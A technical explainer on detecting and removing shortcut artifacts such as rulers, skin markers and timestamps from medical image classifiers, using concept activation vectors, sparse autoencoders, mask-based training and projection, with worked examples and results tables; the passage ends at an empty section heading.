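Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement more narrowly. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every image with the second concept lies further along the CAV than every image without it. The ruler CAV (1, 0.6) is not entangled with hair under this definition, even though hair also affects the measurement, because an image with only a ruler lies further along the CAV than an image with only hair. Cosine similarity captures this partial overlap but does not show whether it comes from the images or from the network.

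### What a correct model should ignore

A developer also has to decide whether and how a correct model would use the concept. Pahde and colleagues mention several medical features for which this decision is harder than it first appears.

Skin tone may share a representation with the colour patterns that indicate disease in a lesion. The diagnosis should not depend on skin tone, but the network may have to measure skin tone to achieve this. Suppose the relevant sign is how much darker the lesion is than the skin around it. A lesion of brightness 5 on skin of brightness 8 has a contrast of 3, and so does a lesion of brightness 2 on skin of brightness 5. If a developer replaced both skin values with their average, 6.5, the contrasts would become 1.5 and 4.5, so the lesion on darker skin would have three times the contrast of the other.

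Pahde and colleagues describe skin markers, the lines that dermatologists draw on the skin, as having medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome. If a dermatologist marks the lesions she already suspects, the ink is evidence of disease, and a classifier that uses it will be more accurate in her clinic. But its predictions will partly reflect her opinion, and it may miss a melanoma that nobody has marked. A classifier meant to provide an independent assessment should therefore ignore the ink.

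Two papers disagree about which diagnoses skin-marker ink is correlated with in the ISIC2019 images. Pahde and colleagues write that the markers appear beside malignant lesions, while Bareeva and colleagues, who include Pahde, link them to ordinary moles and benign keratosis. A developer should count the markers in each class of the training data instead of inferring the correlation from clinical practice.

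A pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, so a classifier that judges heart size should ignore it. But heart disease can lead to both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, so the correlation will probably hold at other hospitals, and a test on their images may not expose the shortcut. The classifier could still be wrong about patients who have a pacemaker and a heart of normal size. If its task were instead to estimate the risk of dying from heart disease, the pacemaker would be legitimate evidence, and removing it would be a mistake.

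### How far artifact directions overlap with valid features

Some methods for removing an artifact assume that the directions of all other concepts are perpendicular to the artifact's direction. Clean images would then all have the same value along the artifact's direction, but their values along the reflection CAV differed. Bareeva and colleagues also found that the CAVs for reflections, band-aids and skin markers were not perpendicular to the average direction of clean images in each lesion class. Suppressing an artifact could therefore change the diagnosis of an image that doesn't contain it.

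Part of the measured overlap may be estimation error. In the same ResNet18, the CAVs for band-aids and skin markers had a cosine similarity of only 0.406 with the change in activation when the researchers added the artifact, even though they had fitted these CAVs to generated pairs. For CAVs fitted to ordinary images in an EfficientNet-B0, the similarities were -0.077 and -0.012, so these CAVs were almost unrelated to the change caused by adding a band-aid or a skin marker.

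Their results for artificial birds are clearer because they controlled the data. They created ten classes of birds and added ten background objects, such as boxes, to half of the training images in class 0 and to no other class. They calculated the cosine similarity between each object's CAV and the average direction of each class in an EfficientNet-B0. Of the 100 similarities, 36 had an absolute value above 0.5. For two random directions in a layer of 1,000 numbers, the absolute value is typically about 0.03.

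Strong overlap doesn't require co-occurrence in training. One object had a similarity of 0.90 with class 2 and -0.80 with class 4, although it had never appeared with either. Resemblance between the birds doesn't explain this, because classes 0 to 3 differed only in their beaks, yet the same object had similarities of -0.27 with class 1 and -0.44 with class 3.

Shortcut learning can also produce overlap. In a second experiment with two classes of birds, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training images from class 0 and relabelled them as class 1. Clean images of class 1 then scored high on the CAV for the box. The last layer of a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations, so an artifact can raise the score only if its direction points partly toward that class's weights. The artifact's direction could still be perpendicular to those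 of the valid features, for instance if the score were the sum of two numbers, one raised by a lesion and the other by the artifact. But ordinary training does not enforce this separation.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, propose adjusting the CAVs after training and leaving the network unchanged. They fit the CAVs for all concepts together and penalise any overlap between them. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the CAVs, each scaled to length 1, then $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The method minimises

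$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the error that an ordinary Pattern-CAV minimises. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. For the ruler and hair CAVs, the second term is $2 \times 0.88^2$, or about 1.55, and it falls to zero when they are perpendicular. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary CAVs. If $\alpha$ is extremely large, almost any set of perpendicular directions is an acceptable solution, whether or not they represent the concepts. The developer can also increase the penalty for selected pairs, such as an artifact and the concept it overlaps with most.

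Neither of their datasets was medical. The first, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, and the networks learned to recognise blond hair. The second contained artificial birds from 50 classes, and 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail. The researchers fitted CAVs to a VGG16 and a ResNet18 on each dataset and measured the average absolute cosine similarity. It fell to zero or nearly zero within 300 rounds of fitting in all four cases.

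To find out what harm this did, they tracked the AUC of each CAV. In most experiments, the average rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its initial value. The change varied between concepts. In the VGG16 trained on faces, "pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most and "black hair" hardly changed. The developer has to check the artifact's own AUC, because the average could hide a loss.

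The result also depends on the penalty strength $\alpha$. The researchers started from random directions and tried values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 made the CAVs perpendicular and gave a higher average AUC than no penalty. Much larger values caused a sharp drop in average AUC.

The adjusted CAVs produced more specific image edits. Moving a face along the ordinary "necktie" CAV in an image generator also added a moustache and glasses, while the adjusted CAV added mainly the necktie. In another test, the researchers inserted a timestamp that often came with a white box. The heatmap for the ordinary timestamp CAV highlighted both, while the heatmap for the adjusted CAV highlighted mainly the timestamp. Suppressing the adjusted direction also caused less unintended damage.

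Erogullari and colleagues use the AUC as a proxy for correct directions, but the tests of classifier CAVs showed that a direction can separate well and still be wrong.

The penalty also treats overlap from the data and overlap from the network the same way. For rulers and hair, turning both CAVs away from each other until they are perpendicular gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But suppose the true directions are (1, 0) for reflections and (0.8, 0.6) for white patches. Turning both equally until they are perpendicular would make each wrong by about 27 degrees. To distinguish the two cases, a developer could refit the CAVs on balanced examples or generated pairs. Any overlap that remains probably comes from the network, and forcing it to zero would distort the directions.

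A layer of $m$ neurons has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but Pahde and colleagues note that networks typically encode more concepts than they have neurons. When a layer does this, the true directions of some concepts must overlap.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activation from this list. Each number in the list belongs to one unit, which ideally responds to a single concept. A common version is trained to minimise

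$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j} |z_{ij}|$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of image $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is its reconstruction, $z_{ij}$ is the value of unit $j$, and $M$ is the number of images. The second term pushes most of the units to zero.

Unlike perpendicular CAVs, the units can represent more concepts than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts in the directions (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each unit takes the dot product of the activation and one of these directions, and replaces a negative result with zero. For an image with only the first concept, the dot products are 1, -0.5 and -0.5, so only the first unit is active. This separation works best when few of the concepts occur in the same image.

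*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to large pretrained networks for medical images. Using 10 units recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on further tasks, and a language model could describe what individual units responded to. The units are therefore promising for finding artifacts, but the results don't show that the 10 most useful ones represent valid medical features.

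A more direct test comes from Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, which they presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026. One of their two datasets was medical. It consisted of ISIC skin images in which 50% of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones had coloured patches. The other contained birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Their method has four steps:

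1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer.
2. Take a small set of images with labels for the artifact, and calculate how strongly each unit's value correlates with the artifact's presence.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
4. Reconstruct the activation from the remaining units and pass it to the unchanged last layer.

The researchers divided the skin images into four groups by diagnosis and presence of a patch, and reported accuracy for the worst group, which was malignant lesions with a patch. They compared the method with two alternatives that also use labels for the artifact. Feature reweighting retrains the last layer on balanced images, and subsampling trains on equal numbers of images from each group. The table shows the worst-group accuracy in percent.

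| Method | ResNet50, 25 labels per group | ResNet50, 200 labels per group | AlexNet, 25 labels per group | AlexNet, 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.5 | 33.5 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Silenced units, labels from all groups | 74.9 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 58.9 |
| Silenced units, labels from benign groups only | 74.3 | 74.6 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| Feature reweighting | 20.6 | 73.0 | 47.0 | 66.1 |
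| Subsampling | 27.7 | 58.1 | 45.2 | 66.5 |

Silencing units worked very well for the ResNet50, even with few labels. The average accuracy over the four groups also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%, so the correction did not harm the other groups as a whole. For the AlexNet, an older network, the gain was much smaller, and both alternatives outperformed silencing once they had 200 labels per group. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the ResNet50's consistent results to units that clearly encode the patches. The method seems to depend on the network having such units.

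The results with labels from benign images alone are the most useful for medicine. These images all have the same diagnosis, so a unit cannot correlate with the patches merely because it detects malignancy. A developer could use the same approach on the original ISIC archive, where many benign lesions have patches but no malignant ones do. Because the archive has no malignant lesions with patches, those in this experiment are probably edited images.

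The researchers did not compare the autoencoder with suppressing a single CAV, so the study does not show whether the autoencoder was necessary. They found that accuracy stayed high until they had silenced more than 70% of the units. They interpret this to mean that the shortcut and the valid features are well separated, but it could also mean that most of the units were rarely active.

### When artifact and disease always occur together

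All of these methods need some images that show only the artifact or only the disease. Suppose every training image with a collapsed lung also shows a chest drain, and no other image does. A classifier can then fit the labels equally well using the drain, the lung or any mixture of the two. The CAVs cannot separate the two concepts, because the images with a drain are exactly the images with the disease. If a drain raises one activation by 1 and a collapsed lung raises another by 1, the Pattern-CAV for both concepts is (1, 1). The penalty on overlap would push these identical vectors apart, but the labels do not determine which one should represent the drain.

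A sparse autoencoder trained on such data may also merge the drain and the collapsed lung into one unit. If every unit's direction has length 1, representing them with separate units requires two values of 1, which add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single unit in the direction of (1, 1) gives the same reconstruction with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is lower when the two are merged.

A few training images that break a misleading correlation can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with fluid or a woman without it. They tested the networks on images with the opposite pattern. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Repeating the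 rare combinations during training until the data were balanced raised the AUC to 0.84.

Müller and Berens also tried to separate the two concepts during training. Their network used one part of its last hidden layer to predict the diagnosis and another to predict the patient's sex, with a penalty if the two parts were statistically dependent. With one version of this penalty, the network reached an AUC of only 0.49 without balancing the data and 0.85 with balancing. Two parts that correctly predict correlated labels will themselves be correlated, so the penalty works against accuracy. A version based on mutual information, another measure of dependence, reached 0.85 without balancing. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends that version to several artifacts at once. However, if the data contained no exceptions to the correlation, balancing would have no cases to repeat, and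 two independent parts could not both predict their labels.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, in which the artifact and the medical feature always appear together in the training data, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of RAD-DINO, a pretrained network for X-rays, using 576 images with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. They then tested it on images with all four combinations, and its accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. Training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0%.

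To correct the shortcut, they trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activations and selected the 120 units that best separated images with and without a collapsed lung. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, describe each unit and rate how likely it was to represent something other than the disease. It gave high ratings to units for drains, ECG leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used these units to derive directions for the artifacts, then trained the classifier to rely on them less. In several versions, the resulting classifier was at least as accurate as one trained on balanced data. A set of eight directions worked better than a single one, perhaps because drains vary in position and path, or because the units had captured several artifacts. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so each patient accounts for four percentage points of a group's accuracy.

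The researchers calculated these directions without using drain labels, but they used more than the original training data. The language model supplied the knowledge that a drain is a treatment and not a sign of disease. The researchers also calculated the directions from 600 additional X-rays, 150 for each combination of drain and disease, and chose their settings on a balanced validation set. Assembling both sets required identifying which X-rays showed drains.

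A hospital may already have X-rays that show the missing combinations. X-rays taken before treatment show a collapsed lung without a drain, and X-rays taken after the lung has expanded again may show a drain without the disease. The X-rays taken before treatment matter most, because those patients still need the diagnosis.

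## Locating an artifact when the model's concept differs from the human one

A CAV represents an artifact as a direction inside the network, but some tasks require knowing which pixels the artifact occupies. For example, one training method penalises a classifier for reacting to marked pixels, and a developer may want to cut a ruler out of one image and paste it into others to build a biased test set. Outlining every ruler by hand is slow, so Pahde and colleagues compute the outlines from the CAV. These outlines mark the pixels the network uses as evidence of the artifact, which can differ from the pixels a person would outline.

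### From a direction to a mask

The computation has three steps:

1. **Multiply.** Take the image's activation $a(x)$ and multiply each number in it by the matching number in the CAV $h$. This gives a list of relevance scores, $R(x) = a(x) \circ h$, where $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.
2. **Propagate.** Use layer-wise relevance propagation to pass these scores back through the earlier layers to the pixels. The result is a concept heatmap.
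3. **Threshold.** Mark every pixel whose relevance exceeds a threshold. Otsu's method chooses the threshold that makes the values within the two resulting groups as similar as possible.

Suppose the activation is (4, 1, 2) and the CAV for rulers is (0.5, 0, -0.5). The relevance scores are then (2, 0, -1), so the first neuron counts as evidence for a ruler and the third as evidence against one. The scores add up to 1, which is the bias score also used to rank images by how likely they are to contain the artifact. The heatmap divides this score among the pixels.

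A concept heatmap starts from the score for a concept such as "ruler", whereas an ordinary heatmap starts from the score for a class such as melanoma. Because the diagnosis plays no part in calculating a concept heatmap, the heatmap can highlight a ruler even if rulers don't affect the classifier's diagnosis.

### Two ways to score a mask

When researchers insert an artifact themselves, they know exactly which pixels it covers and can compare the heatmap with this true mask. One measure is the share of relevance that falls inside it:

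$$\text{relevance inside} = \frac{\text{relevance within the true mask}}{\text{total relevance}}$$

*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, lists this measure as relevance mass accuracy. The other measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares the thresholded mask $P$ with the true mask $T$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

The score is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 when the masks are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

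A mask can have a low IoU even when every pixel it marks belongs to the artifact. If the artifact covers 1,000 pixels and the computed mask marks 200 of them and nothing else, the IoU is 200/1,000, or 0.2. A mask of 5,000 pixels that contains the whole artifact also scores 0.2, but 4,000 of its pixels are wrong. The IoU alone doesn't distinguish these errors, although they affect training differently. Training with the small mask would leave most of the artifact unpenalised, while training with the large one would discourage the classifier from using healthy or diseased tissue.

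### The timestamp and the microscope circle

Pahde and colleagues measured both quantities for the timestamp in HyperKvasir and the microscope artifact in ISIC2019.

| Network and layer | Microscope: relevance inside | Microscope: IoU | Timestamp: relevance inside | Timestamp: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
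| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The computed masks cover the timestamp fairly well when the layer is well chosen, but for the microscope artifact the IoU never exceeds 0.16. A person would outline this artifact as the whole dark region around the circular view, whereas the example heatmaps for both networks highlight only the border of the circle.

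The low IoU is expected if the mask follows the border. For example, an image 200 pixels wide and high might show a bright circle of radius 90 pixels on a dark background. A band 10 pixels wide, centred on the circle's edge, would have an IoU of 0.17 with the dark region, and 51% of the band would lie inside that region. Both figures are close to the best ones in the table. Detecting an edge takes pixels on both sides of it, so about half the relevance would fall on the bright side even if the network responded only to the edge. The lower figures for deeper layers suggest that some of their relevance also fell away from the edge.

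### Is the heatmap wrong, or the human outline?

Pahde and colleagues interpret the border as the part of the artifact that the models detect. This is plausible, because the filters in an image network respond mainly to changes in brightness, and a uniformly black area contains none. The border also appears in every image with the artifact, so a network can recognise the artifact from the border alone, and its training doesn't require it to represent the rest. On this view, the heatmap is correct, and the IoU is low because the model's concept differs from the human one.

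The heatmap could also be missing something that the network uses. Because these CAVs use only each feature's highest value, they can capture whether something dark appears in the image but not how much of the image is dark, which the classifier's later layers may still use. Multiplying by the activation also gives inactive neurons no relevance. If the network recognises the dark region partly by the absence of skin texture, the heatmap cannot show this.

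The propagation step can also introduce errors. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested heatmaps on networks that answer questions about an object in an artificial scene. For an object of $K$ pixels, it measured the fraction of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lay on the object. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best of the methods compared, but its average was only 0.72.

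The method used to fit a CAV can also change which part of a concept it highlights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared ordinary classifier CAVs with segmentation CAVs, which learn to predict an object's outline from the features at each position. For "car", the ordinary CAV highlighted wheels and road, while the segmentation CAV highlighted the whole car's surface. The layer evidently contained information about both, so a heatmap that shows only a circle's border doesn't prove that the network represents only the border.

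Segmentation CAVs put 23% of their positive relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 16% for ordinary CAVs. They also depended less on the surroundings. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images reduced the accuracy of ordinary CAVs from 83% to 55%, and that of segmentation CAVs from 63% to 59%. But fitting segmentation CAVs requires outlined examples, which the developer lacks. At best, they could extend a few dozen hand-drawn outlines to the rest of a dataset.

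Concept heatmaps can still expose a faulty CAV. For "building", the ordinary CAV often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. This error was hard to notice in other visualisations of the CAV.

A researcher could test the heatmap directly by pasting a thin dark ring into some clean images and a dark region with a gradually fading edge into others. If the ring alone changed the diagnosis as much as the full artifact does, the heatmap would be right. Pahde and colleagues do not report such a test, but the images would be easy to make. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, generated dark corners with both sharp and blurred edges for training data.

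Their work also shows that the artifact has a natural counterpart. The circular lens of a dermatoscope leaves dark corners in a photograph unless the dermatologist zooms in or crops them out. In the collection they used, more melanoma images than other images had these corners. Two of the researchers had found earlier that large dark corners biased classifiers towards melanoma. Larger dark corners usually also have a longer visible border, so the bias could come from the border rather than the area.

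### Artifacts without a location, and networks without a usable heatmap

Pahde and colleagues treat brightness as impossible to localise because a brightness shift covers the whole radiograph, so the share of relevance inside its true mask would always be 1. The artifact in the heart recordings has a location in time, so they marked the first second of each recording.

The best layer for finding images with an artifact may be a poor one for locating it within them. In the VGG16, layer 4 ranked timestamp images best, but only 18% of the relevance there fell on the timestamp. The two measures of localisation can also favour different layers. For the timestamp in the ResNet50, block 3 has the most relevance on the timestamp, but block 2 has the highest IoU. A developer would have to outline the artifact by hand in a few images and choose the layer that best reproduces those outlines.

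Relevance propagation doesn't work reliably on vision transformers, so Pahde and colleagues instead divided each image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each patch contributed to the CAV's score. This method can mark only whole patches. If one patch covered a dark corner, the mask would include the entire corner even if the transformer responded only to its edge. The mask could then match the human outline without showing what the transformer responded to. The researchers show examples of these masks but do not report how accurate they were.

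*ViConEx-Med* (2025) builds localisation into a medical transformer. The model has a separate token (an internal list of numbers) for each concept, and the token's attention to each part of the image provides a map of the concept. This avoids superpixels, but the method can't explain an existing classifier, so a developer would have to adopt the new model.

### Training a classifier to ignore marked pixels

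Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) is the main correction method that depends on masks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_d \left( m_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k \right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, $x_d$ is the value of pixel $d$, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The mask value $m_d$ is 1 for pixels the classifier should ignore and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how much the prediction changes when the pixel changes slightly. If the derivative is 3 for a marked pixel, the penalty for that pixel is $9\lambda$. Unmarked pixels are never penalized. The full loss also includes a standard term that keeps the network's weights small.

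Ross and colleagues penalise reactions to irrelevant pixels rather than reward reactions to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how strong the right reaction should be. They penalise these reactions rather than delete the marked pixels because even masks drawn by people may be imprecise. Masks for a small part of the data can be enough. In one test, a network could classify tiny artificial images by either of two rules. They made it switch rules with 50 marked examples, 0.2% of the dataset, by including marked examples in every training step.

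### What imprecise masks cost

Pahde and colleagues trained with three kinds of mask: the concept heatmap, a thresholded version of it, and the true mask. The values in the unthresholded heatmap give some pixels a larger penalty than others. The table shows accuracy on the biased test set and the share of relevance on the artifact, this time measured in ordinary heatmaps for the diagnosis.

| Network and mask | Microscope: biased accuracy | Microscope: relevance on artifact | Timestamp: biased accuracy | Timestamp: relevance on artifact |
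|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no correction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| VGG16, heatmap | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| VGG16, thresholded | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| VGG16, true mask | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| ResNet50, no correction | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| ResNet50, heatmap | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| ResNet50, thresholded | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| ResNet50, true mask | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

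In the VGG16, the microscope masks were poor, with an IoU of at most 0.14 at the layers measured, yet training with the thresholded masks restored as much accuracy as training with the true ones. Accuracy on clean skin images fell slightly with all three sets of masks, from 0.85 to 0.81 or 0.82.

This is indirect evidence that the VGG16 relied on the border. If it had relied on the dark interior, a penalty on the border should have left much of the shortcut intact. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a penalty at the border can also change how it responds to the interior.

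In the ResNet50, the computed masks gave a biased accuracy of 0.43 or 0.44 for the microscope, compared with 0.51 for the true masks. The missing interior may not explain this difference, because the gap was still 0.05 to 0.06 for the timestamp, which the ResNet50's CAVs located well. The researchers also chose each penalty strength on validation data, and for the microscope they used a penalty five times as strong with the computed masks as with the true ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

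The larger problem is that RRR did not work well in this network even with perfect masks. The corrected network's accuracy was 0.51 on biased images, far below its 0.84 on clean images, and the relevance on the artifact barely changed. Better localisation would have recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

RRR with true masks had mixed results elsewhere too. In the vision transformer, biased accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.59 for the microscope but only from 0.42 to 0.54 for the timestamp. In the heart recordings, the false alarm rate for left ventricular hypertrophy fell from 0.43 to 0.32, but relevance on the marked second rose from 0.48 to 0.57.

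### Why a correct mask may not be enough

These results are probably weak because the penalty applies only to small changes around the training images. Suppose a pixel has the value 0 when the artifact covers it and 0.6 when it shows skin. A network's melanoma score could be flat near both values and jump at 0.3. The penalty would then be zero because the derivative is zero at both values, but inserting the artifact would still change the score by the full jump.

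In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for a simple class of models. They show that the penalty prevents such changes only if the model is very smooth, meaning its output varies slowly everywhere, and that a model this smooth may be unable to learn valid distinctions. They propose training on altered images instead. For each image, an algorithm searches for the change to the marked pixels that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the altered image.

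The test used ISIC images with coloured patches and a small network with four convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the three image groups. Accuracy on the third group, benign lesions with a patch, was above 96% in every case.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 67.1 | 63.2 |
| Altered images | 65.4 | 71.7 |
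| Both | 69.6 | 70.4 |

The gradient penalty helped with benign lesions but made the network miss many more malignant ones. Combining the penalty with altered images reduced these extra misses but did not eliminate them. The test has no group of malignant lesions with a patch, where this shortcut is most dangerous, so it does not measure how much protection any of the methods would give in that case.

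Training on altered images also becomes harder as the marked area grows, because the algorithm has to search more possible changes for the worst one. A large dark region would therefore be harder to train on than a small patch. If the mask covered only the border of that region, training would never alter the interior. Heo and colleagues leave the effect of incomplete masks to future work.

### When the same masks serve for training and testing

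Natural artifacts come without true masks, so errors in the computed ones can affect the evaluation as well as the training. In their 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues used computed masks to train with RRR, to measure the relevance remaining on natural artifacts, and to cut out artifacts to paste into the biased test images. They corrected a VGG16 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties in place. Relevance fell from 45.5% to 15.7% on band-aids and from 24.2% to 8.5% on rulers. Accuracy on images with the artifact pasted in rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 71.5% to 74.5% for band-aids and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers.

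If a computed mask leaves out part of a ruler, the classifier can learn to use that part instead. The measured relevance would fall, and the pasted rulers would lack that part, so both checks could understate how much the classifier still relies on rulers. Outlining the artifact by hand in a sample of test images would avoid this, and the sample could be much smaller than the training set.

A fall in relevance can also overstate how much a model has been corrected when the artifact's position is known. In the same study, RRR reduced the relevance on an inserted line of text in a VGG16 from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on images with the text rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. The researchers had retrained only the network's last layer, and they suggest that this was not enough for it to learn another way of recognising the lesions.

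## Removing an artifact from a trained model and the damage to valid features

Training with masks requires the training data, and it cannot handle an artifact without an outline, such as a brightness shift. A developer who has a CAV for the artifact can instead leave the network's weights unchanged and correct its activations each time it processes an image. This takes almost no computation, but it can cause what researchers call collateral damage, which is harm to valid features whose directions overlap with the artifact's.

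### Projecting out a direction

Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues developed, moves every image to the same position along the artifact's CAV. Bareeva and colleagues write the correction as

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar{a}_-)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the image's activation, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $\bar{a}_-$ is the average activation of example images without the artifact. The dot product measures how far the image lies from this average along the CAV, and the formula subtracts that distance along the CAV. The later layers compute the diagnosis from $a'$. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the CAV for rulers is (1, 0), and images without rulers average (2, 3). An image with a ruler at (5, 4) moves to (2, 4). For several artifacts, the method removes every direction their CAVs span, so correcting ten artifacts can eliminate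 ten dimensions.

The method assumes that adding the artifact to an image moves its activation along the CAV $v$. It also assumes that all other concepts are perpendicular to $v$, so that the correction leaves clean images unchanged. The overlaps that Bareeva and colleagues measured show that this second assumption seldom holds.

Projecting out the ruler CAV can also weaken valid features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the ruler CAV is (1, 0) and dark streaks in a lesion have the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. A lesion with a streak signal of 10 adds (6, 8) to the activation, and the projection reduces this to (0, 8). A later layer that measures streaks along their own direction now gets $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$, or 64% of the original signal. In general, a feature with cosine similarity $c$ to the CAV keeps a share of $1 - c^2$ when measured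 this way, which is 91% for a similarity of 0.3 and 19% for 0.9. The effect on the diagnosis depends on the later layers, which lose the whole streak signal if they use only the first coordinate to detect streaks and none of it if they use only the second.

The same arithmetic gives the share of an artifact that survives projection when the CAV is inaccurate. The best CAV that Bareeva and colleagues found for reflections in a ResNet18 had a similarity of 0.617 with the true change in activation, so projection should leave about 62% of the reflection signal. In a VGG16 the similarity was 0.919, which should leave about 16%. Consistent with this, the share of heatmap relevance on pasted reflections fell after correction from 46.3% to 21.1% in the VGG16 but only from 23.9% to 19.0% in the ResNet18.

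### What projection cost on medical images

Pahde and colleagues applied P-ClArC to networks that had learned an inserted artifact: the black circle in ISIC2019, the timestamp in HyperKvasir and the brightness shift in CheXpert. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction.

| Network and dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Biased, before | Biased, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
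| VGG16, HyperKvasir | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| VGG16, CheXpert | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50, ISIC2019 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, HyperKvasir | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

In every case, the correction improved performance on biased images and reduced it on clean images. The worst result was for the VGG16 on skin images. The corrected network was right less often than a program that always answered "mole", which would be right about half the time because ordinary moles make up about half of ISIC2019.

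Pahde and colleagues single out CheXpert as the dataset where the VGG16's clean accuracy dropped drastically, and they attribute the drop to collateral damage. But their figures show a loss of only 0.06 on CheXpert, compared with 0.19 on HyperKvasir and 0.43 on ISIC2019, so a reader who relied on the text alone would look for the problem in the wrong dataset. Collateral damage probably explains the loss on all three datasets.

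In five of the six rows, the corrected network was more accurate on biased images than on clean ones. The correction gives every image the same value along the CAV, so if inserting the artifact changed an activation only in that direction, the clean and biased versions of an image would become identical and the two accuracies would be equal. The artifact must also change the activations in other directions, which a single CAV does not capture.

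Projection can also make a network give the same answer to almost every image. When Bareeva and colleagues suppressed three natural artifacts in an EfficientNet-B0, its accuracy on clean ISIC2019 images fell from 85.3% to 51.5%, and its F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the network finds with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. A network that gives the same answer to every image and is right 51.5% of the time has an F1 score of 68% for that class and 0% for the other seven, which also averages 8.5%. The corrected network had apparently almost stopped distinguishing between lesions, which the accuracy alone does not show.

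### Correcting only the images that need it

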